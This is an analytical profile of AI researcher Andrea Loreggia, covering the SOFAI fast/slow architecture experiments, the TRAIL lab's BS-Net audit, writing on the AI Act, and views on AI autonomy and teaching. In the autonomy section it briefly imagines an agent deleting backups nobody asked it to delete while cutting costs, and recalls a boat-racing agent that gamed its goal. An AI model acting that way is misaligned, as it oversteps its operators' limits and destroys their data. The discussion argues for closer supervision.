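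Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in a paper with the same main title, turned the proposal into an architecture called SOFAI, for "slow and fast AI". It has fast solvers that rely on past experience, slow solvers that reason, and a supervising component that chooses between them. The design resembles the solver selection from Loreggia's IBM internship, but in SOFAI a fast solver always answers first. The supervising component then uses that answer and the solver's confidence in it to decide whether to call a slow solver.

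Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, tested the design on a 9 × 9 grid, where the system has to travel from a start cell to a goal. The thresholds below are theirs, and the other numbers are invented to illustrate a single move:

1. The fast solver looks at past moves from the current cell and proposes going right, with a confidence of 0.3.
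2. The supervising component makes a quick check. It accepts the proposal if the system has made more than 200 earlier decisions in this cell, the current path is going about as well as usual, and confidence is above 0.4. Here confidence is too low.
3. A more careful check begins. If the slow solver has hardly ever acted in this cell, the supervising component picks a solver at random. In this case it has acted often enough.
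4. The supervising component divides the time the slow solver usually needs, 20 milliseconds, by the time left, 100 milliseconds. The cost is 0.2. A cost above 1 would mean there was no time, and the fast proposal would stand.
5. Past results suggest a reward of −30 with the slow solver and −60 with the fast proposal. The gain of 30, divided by 0.2, is 150. This is above the threshold of 0, so the slow solver chooses the move.
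6. The system stores the move and its result, which the fast solver can use next time.

With a threshold of 0, any expected gain is enough to call the slow solver if there is time. The system in the reported tests therefore did not really weigh the effort of thinking against its benefit.

Two of the printed formulas also look wrong for this task. The quick check divides the current path's reward by the usual reward and treats a low ratio as a bad sign. But every move subtracts points, so both numbers are normally negative and a worse path gives a higher ratio. The fast solver multiplies expected reward by confidence, so a move worth −20 with confidence 0.9 scores −18 and loses to a move worth −60 with confidence 0.2, which scores −12. The formulas would work if the program first shifted the rewards above zero. The group's 2025 version uses neither formula.

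### The grid experiment

The slow solver was a psychological model of choice called multi-alternative decision field theory. It switches attention between two aims, reaching the goal and avoiding penalties, and accumulates a preference for each possible move. The scoring deducted 4 points for each move and 50 for each broken constraint, and added 10 for reaching the goal. Each move had a one-in-ten chance of going wrong.

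Ganapini and colleagues generated ten grids and had each system make 1,000 trips on every grid. They compared three versions of the combined system with the fast solver alone, the slow solver alone, and two reinforcement learning agents, one of which ignored the constraints. The combined system earned better rewards in less time than either of its solvers alone. At first it mostly used the slow solver, and after about 450 trips it used the fast one more often. The fast solver had improved by learning from the slow solver's moves.

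Two articles from 2025 give exact figures for a later version, with ten grids and 500 trips on each. Loreggia co-wrote both. Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, report these averages:

| System | Moves per trip | Reward | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | 21.55 | −621.68 | 26.28 |
| Slow solver alone | 11.47 | −208.07 | 235.84 |
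| Combined system | 16.31 | −156.37 | 99.61 |

Their table shows that the combined system had the best reward, but the slow solver found shorter routes and the fast solver took less time. This contradicts their text, which describes the combined system as better on all three measures.

The other article, *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), lists Loreggia as corresponding author. In its experiments, the combined system's performance depended heavily on the fast solver. When the fast solver made a quarter of its moves at random, which stopped it getting stuck in loops, the combined system beat the slow solver on all three measures, with an average reward of −121.50. In one further set of tests with fewer constrained moves, however, the slow solver alone averaged −40.26, while the combined system ranged from −38.42 to −429.75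 depending on the fast solver's randomness.

This version also had a setting for risk aversion. Raising it from lowest to highest cut broken constraints from 1.75 to 0.94 per trip and increased the slow solver's share of moves from 22% to 34%. The setting offers useful control, but the system still broke almost one constraint per trip at its most cautious.

The experiments show that the switching rule can save time without losing quality when a system solves the same small problem repeatedly. A 9 × 9 grid has at most 648 combinations of cell and move, few enough for the system to store them all. The start, the goal and the constraints stayed the same throughout each run, so the experiments didn't test whether experience on one grid helps on another. In 2021 the group acknowledged that the design assumed enough past experience of exactly the same problem. In the 2022 tests, the ordinary reinforcement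 learning agents did about as well as the combined system, so the results don't show that two kinds of solver are needed.

The claim that the system behaves like a human is weaker still. Ganapini and colleagues compared its routes with those of the decision field model, which stood in for people. But the system also used that model as its slow solver, so some resemblance was inevitable, and no human participants navigated the grids. In *Machine thinking, fast and slow*, Bonnefon objects more generally that machines do not think fast and slow in the human sense, and that the analogy can mislead the people who use them. The group itself said in 2025 that SOFAI simulates the interaction of the two modes without copying the brain.

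The grid also provides little evidence about ethics. Breaking a constraint there loses 50 points, and the system does so when the violation seems worth the loss. The people in the line-cutting study also considered what would happen if everybody cut in line, which has no equivalent in the grid.

### Planning, goal recognition and language models

Planning is a more demanding test because it requires a whole sequence of actions. Fabiano and colleagues used Plansformer, a language model trained on planning problems, as the fast solver, and paired it with either Fast Downward or LPG, both established planning programs. They ran 100 problems from each of six standard domains, with a limit of 60 seconds per solver.

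Plansformer alone produced correct plans for 71% of the problems and Fast Downward alone for 76%. Together they reached 84%, taking 8.7 seconds on average compared with 17.1 for Fast Downward alone. LPG alone solved every problem in 0.66 seconds. Adding Plansformer raised the time to 2.44 seconds but also raised the share of plans that were as short as possible from 46% to 76%. The benefit of combining solvers therefore depends on which slow solver is available and whether the user cares more about speed or quality.

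At Brescia, Loreggia also worked on goal recognition, the task of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from its actions. *Fast and Slow Goal Recognition*, written with Mattia Chiari, Alfonso Gerevini, Luca Putelli and Ivan Serina, appeared at the AAMAS conference in 2024, according to dblp. The paper applied the fast and slow approach outside Loreggia's collaboration with Rossi, Mattei and Venable.

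Language models have changed the argument for the architecture. Fabiano and colleagues describe a dispute between researchers who think these models can reason and check themselves, which might make a separate supervising component unnecessary, and others who see them only as very large fast solvers. Loreggia and the co-authors favoured a separate component, partly because large models are expensive and hard to govern. Models that reason at length have since made it difficult to argue that language models are only fast solvers, so the case for SOFAI now rests mainly on cost and control. Rossi emphasises control in IBM's *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, describing SOFAI as a way to govern systems of many agents and tools, with decisions that people can audit.

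*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) uses an ordinary language model as the fast solver and a reasoning model as the slow one. It criticises earlier versions for only choosing between solvers when the two could work together repeatedly on the same problem. *Dual Process Motion Planning* (2026) describes how solutions from the slow solver can train the fast one, so the system needs less slow reasoning over time.

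The 2025 overview that Loreggia co-wrote also proposes an ethical use, in which a language model answers quickly and other solvers supply information about values, either as explicit knowledge in the model's prompt or as further training data. The group presented this as a future extension, and its published experiments still dealt with grids and plans.

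## The post at Brescia and public statements on AI

Loreggia joined the University of Brescia's Department of Information Engineering in 2022 on the type of fixed-term contract that serves as Italy's tenure track. A university can promote a researcher on this contract to associate professor without an open competition if they pass an evaluation and hold the national scientific habilitation, a state qualification for professorships in a particular field. Loreggia obtained habilitations in both computer science and information processing systems in 2023.

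Three professors met by video on 11 November 2024 to assess Loreggia's teaching, research activity and publications. They unanimously found Loreggia suitable for promotion, according to the minutes of the Università degli Studi di Brescia. Loreggia had taught undergraduates at Padova from 2018 to 2022 and at Brescia since 2022, and sat on the editorial boards of three international journals. Loreggia also had 61 publications indexed in Scopus, a bibliographic database, 19 of them in journals. The works submitted for closer reading included five articles in *IEEE Access* and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* and eight papers from very selective conferences. The committee rated their rigour as excellent and their originality and relevance as very good.

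Loreggia was the only candidate, so the committee compared Loreggia's record only with the requirements of the post. The committee's chair, Alfonso Gerevini of Brescia, had co-written two of the submitted works and declared this, as the rules require. The other two members, from Padova and Verona, had written none of them.

Loreggia had the new title by 10 March 2025, according to *Presente e futuro dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2025), the Università degli Studi di Brescia's notice for a guest seminar on a law degree course. Loreggia still had it on 16 March 2026, the date of a second seminar on the same course, announced in the university's *Ripensare l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026). Biographies that still call Loreggia an assistant professor are out of date.

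Besides planning and goal recognition, Loreggia's recent research includes image analysis, such as tracing roads in aerial and satellite images and detecting skin. The University of Brescia's publication list, *LOREGGIA, Andrea*, also includes a 2025 paper he wrote with Aspromonte, Contissa and Galli on an automated fake-news detector, which they present as explainable and usable on any subject.

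### TRAIL and its audits

At Brescia, Loreggia also works in the TRustworthy AI Lab (TRAIL), an interdepartmental laboratory. TRAIL says it was founded because lawyers, bioethicists, doctors, engineers and data analysts need to work together on AI. Lawyers have to decide who is liable when a system causes harm, but the laboratory puts more emphasis on managing the risks beforehand.

Eight researchers from four departments described the laboratory at a conference in June 2025, with Loreggia the only one from information engineering. Buzi, Cacace and colleagues, in *Advancing Trustworthy in AI*, list five projects:

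- an assessment of generative AI in higher education, with more than 170 participants and organisations around the world
- an audit of a system that scores lung damage in COVID-19 patients
- VIPPSTAR, an EU project on the health of visually impaired children and adolescents
- DORIAN GRAY, an EU project on cognitive decline in people with cardiovascular disease
- AI4Gov-X, which includes a master's programme on AI for future leaders in the public sector

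They do not say which of them works on which project, so the list shows the laboratory's range more clearly than Loreggia's own contribution.

TRAIL's main auditing method is Z-Inspection. Roberto Zicari and colleagues devised it, and the Brescia laboratory is one of several affiliated with their initiative, as TRAIL's *Z-inspection® initiative* explains. An audit has three phases:

1. Set up. The organisers assemble a team from several disciplines, look for conflicts of interest, and decide what the audit will cover.
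2. Assess. The team describes realistic situations in which people would use the system. Groups of specialists then write separate reports on the problems they see, and the team sorts these problems under a common set of headings.
3. Resolve. The team deals with conflicts between values, makes recommendations and, where necessary, plans how to monitor the system over time.

The headings are the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that the European Commission's expert group drew up. They cover human control, safety and reliability, personal data, transparency, fair treatment of different groups, effects on society and the environment, and accountability.

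### The COVID-19 lung-scoring system

BS-Net is a neural network that estimates lung damage from chest X-rays. Engineers and radiologists in Brescia built it during the first wave of the pandemic, when the city's main hospital was overwhelmed. Radiologists there had started to use the Brixia score, which divides the lungs into six zones and gives each a mark from 0 (no abnormality) to 3 (most severe), so the maximum total is 18.

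The system finds the lungs in the image, moves them to a standard position and estimates the six marks. It also reports its confidence in each mark and maps the areas that most affected the result, by blanking out small regions of the image and checking how the estimate changes. The developers had 4,703 X-rays from one month at the hospital and kept about 450 for testing.

The hospital began using BS-Net experimentally in December 2020. Allahabadi, Amann and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Trustworthy AI in Times of COVID-19*, then applied Z-Inspection to it, with eight working groups that included ethicists, lawyers, doctors and technical experts. Three radiologists from outside the hospital found that the system was easy to use and located the lungs very accurately, but they did not think the score was robust enough to differences in how X-rays are taken, such as a shallow breath, which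 can change it. The score also cannot distinguish a collapsed area of lung from one filled with fluid, because both look denser, and it is not specific to COVID-19.

The team also looked at when a radiologist should see the estimate. At first the system showed it only after the radiologist had made a decision. The hospital's radiologists asked to see it earlier because that suited their workflow better, and this became the default. The outside radiologists warned that seeing the estimate earlier might bias the person reading the X-ray, especially someone young. This is a real drawback, because one purpose of BS-Net was to catch tired radiologists' mistakes, and it is most useful for that when radiologists make their decisions independently of the estimate.

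Allahabadi and colleagues advised against using the system without a radiologist. It would need further validation outside Brescia, and people and machines make different kinds of mistakes, even when the machine makes fewer.

The audit was a self-assessment, and two of the system's developers, Alberto Signoroni and Mattia Savardi, helped write it. The outside radiologists' criticisms are therefore more informative than the general praise. The OECD's *Assessing Trustworthy AI in times of COVID-19* (2023) also cautions that Z-Inspection highlights possible ethical problems and does not give a final verdict on a system.

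Loreggia co-wrote the 2025 TRAIL overview, but not the main BS-Net paper or the audit. Signoroni and Savardi, who also co-wrote the overview, worked on the paper and the audit, and Giovanni Sartor, Loreggia's collaborator from Florence, took part in the audit. In the overview, Buzi and colleagues write that BS-Net played a key role in helping doctors identify critical cases early, which is a stronger claim than the audit supports. Allahabadi and colleagues report in the audit that the extreme overload of the first wave did not return after the system went into use. By mid-April 2021, BS-Net had processed more than 19,000 images, but radiologists had handled only a fraction of them through its interface.

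### Writing on regulation and online platforms

Loreggia has written about rules for AI mostly with others. The Università degli Studi di Brescia lists these works, among others:

| Year | Work | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *An ethical perspective on Artificial Intelligence* | Quintarelli, Corea, Fossa, Sapienza |
| 2020 | *Artificial intelligence research for fighting political polarisation* | Mattei, Quintarelli |
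| 2021 | *Algorithmic bias, filter bubble e echo chamber* | Corea, Fossa, Sapienza, Quintarelli |
| 2022 | *Artificial Intelligence and the moderation of digital platforms* | Sartor |
| 2023 | *A principle-based approach to AI: the case for European Union and Italy* | Corea, Fossa, Quintarelli, Sapienza |
| 2024 | *Ai Act, un testo lungo e complesso* | Capacci, Galli, Maroccia |

The four people who wrote the last of these also wrote a detailed note on the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, for a public finance observatory at the Università Cattolica. It appeared on 22 February 2024, before the European Parliament's final vote. In *Il nuovo regolamento europeo sull'IA*, Capacci, Galli and colleagues (2024) have no doubt that AI needs some form of regulation, even though nobody knows what it will be able to do in six months or three years. They object to the legislators' approach.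 They find the text long, tortuous and very hard to interpret, but concede that a better one might not have been possible on such an elusive subject.

They counted 88,610 words in the Act, three times as many as in the EU's general regulation on product safety, and 170 uses of the phrase "fundamental rights", which they took as a sign of uncertainty. But word counts don't show that a law is unclear, and by their own count Italy's banking code is longer. Their reading of the rules for high-risk systems is more convincing. One provision treats everything on a list as high-risk, and the next exempts any listed system that poses no significant risk, so a company can't tell from the list alone whether the rules apply to it. The exemption does give some guidance, since it covers systems that do not materially influence a decision.

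Capacci and colleagues also criticised the special rules for general-purpose models. The Act mostly classifies AI by how people use it, but it singles out some general-purpose models by the computing power used to develop them. They argued that a very large language model could be harmless if it only offered suggestions. This argument is weaker now, because companies use the same models as agents that take actions. But the four also pointed out that a model with many possible uses is hard to classify by use, which is a good reason for having separate rules.

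Their main practical worry was the cost. Each country would need authorities with experts in many fields, which could overlap with existing regulators and burden companies with paperwork. Large technology companies could cope, but small firms and start-ups might not, unless countries set up effective regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test their systems and get help complying. TRAIL is now leading the creation of such a sandbox for children's digital health, as part of VIPPSTAR. Ideally, the four would have limited regulation to putting into practice seven principles, which are essentially the seven requirements used in Z-Inspection.

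In April 2024, Loreggia co-wrote another note for the observatory, *Intelligenza Artificiale, cosa fa davvero* (Arcano, Capacci and colleagues, 2024). It collected examples of what AI was already doing, such as automating 60–70% of a bank's machine-readable paper transfer orders. Loreggia and his co-authors thought any improvement in productivity and people's well-being from AI would depend on whether governments and companies could encourage innovation while keeping the risks low. They also wrote that people stand behind every decision an AI system makes, and that AI complements human intelligence rather than replacing it.

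### Risks and responsibility

Loreggia returned to these subjects in a 2025 presentation for Italy's National Institute for Astrophysics. Loreggia, in *Intelligenza Artificiale e Ricerca. Etica e Diritti tra Innovazione e Responsabilità*, gives these as the risks of AI:

- little or no information about how companies develop new models
- the rapid spread of the tools
- fake news
- persuasion
- influence on people's preferences, including through nudging

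The last risk complicates Loreggia's earlier research. If an AI system has already shifted a person's preferences, a program that follows that person's CP-net will follow the shifted preferences. Comparing the CP-net with ethical priorities would reveal the shift only if it moved the person's preferences further from those priorities.

Loreggia is also concerned about cognitive offloading, the handing of mental tasks to external tools. Loreggia cites the study *Your Brain on ChatGPT* as evidence that using language models reduces critical thinking, mental engagement and people's ability to quote their own work. The study was about writing essays, so it is narrower evidence than that summary suggests. In the slides, Loreggia dismisses pretending that AI doesn't exist as senseless and recommends using it to strengthen human abilities rather than replace them.

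Loreggia holds that AI has no rights or duties under European or Italian law, so responsibility falls on the people and companies that develop, deploy or use it. A provider may be responsible for distributing a defective system, a company for using the system's output in a contract or a decision, and a user for knowingly producing harmful content. The advice to scientists is likewise that they remain responsible for all their results, should disclose which tools they used and how, and should not use AI to review other scientists' papers or funding proposals.

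Loreggia considers local and national rules insufficient because AI companies are hard to tie to one place and have more technical and economic resources than individual states. The slides also describe efforts by international organisations such as the UN and UNESCO as absent, scarce or very limited. These views are compatible with the 2024 criticism of the AI Act, since someone can want rules that cover many countries and still find a particular set badly written.

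### Whether AI is autonomous

In the slides, Loreggia also warns that describing machines in human terms causes misunderstandings, and he gives autonomy as one example. He traces the word to the Greek for "self" and "law". In this sense, being autonomous means having the power to give oneself a law, and AI is not autonomous because it needs an input and objectives.

"Autonomy" can also mean the ability to act without supervision. AI agents in 2026 can work for hours on a goal someone has given them. They write and run programs, check the results and change their approach without asking for approval at every step. Loreggia's claim is still correct in the Greek sense, because such an agent did not choose its overall goal, but the agent has considerable autonomy in the other sense. An earlier slide allows for this by quoting the OECD's definition of AI, under which systems vary in their levels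 of autonomy.

Needing a goal is also a weaker limit than it sounds. If a company tells an agent to reduce the cost of running its website by the morning, the agent has to choose the intermediate steps, and it might delete old backups, which nobody told it to do. The boat-racing agent that Rossi and Mattei used as an example also got its goal from people and pursued it in a way they did not want. Nor does the input have to come from a person each time, since one program can start another.

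For safety, I think the ability to act unsupervised matters more than the origin of the goal, because an agent can cause harm before anyone checks its actions. The BS-Net auditors used "autonomous" to mean unsupervised when they advised against running the system without a radiologist. Loreggia has recognised the problem too. In the note on the AI Act, Capacci and colleagues saw many risks in letting a machine make the final decision, as in self-driving cars. The slide is right about where goals come from, but that is no reason to worry less about what agents can do.

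Loreggia's view of responsibility doesn't depend on the claim about autonomy. A court could still hold the company responsible for the deleted backups. But dividing the blame among the developer, the company and the employee who wrote the instruction would be harder if none of them had foreseen the deletion.

No known public statement by Loreggia addresses humans losing control of AI or AI causing human extinction. This absence is not evidence that Loreggia either shares or rejects those concerns.

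### Coding and exams

Loreggia's most recent public remarks are about teaching. Daniele Ardenghi interviewed four professors from different departments of the university for *Intelligenza artificiale?*, published in Giornale di Brescia on 10 November 2026. Loreggia called the impact of AI on writing code "devastating", explaining that it does almost everything, and does it very well, at least when the aim is a rough first version. This is a stronger statement than the 2024 note's general claim that AI complements human intelligence, although it concerns only coding.

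Loreggia doesn't think AI can be banned from projects that students do at home, and expects them to use it in their jobs. But Loreggia thinks students should use it critically, and wants to know how and where they used it when they prepare something like a presentation. They still write code on paper in the exam.

This fits the concern about cognitive offloading, because a paper exam shows whether students can write a program unaided. It tests less directly whether they can find faults in a program written by AI, which they will also need to do to use the tools critically at work. Simona Cacace, a law professor who also works in TRAIL, said in the same article that teaching as well as assessment would have to change.
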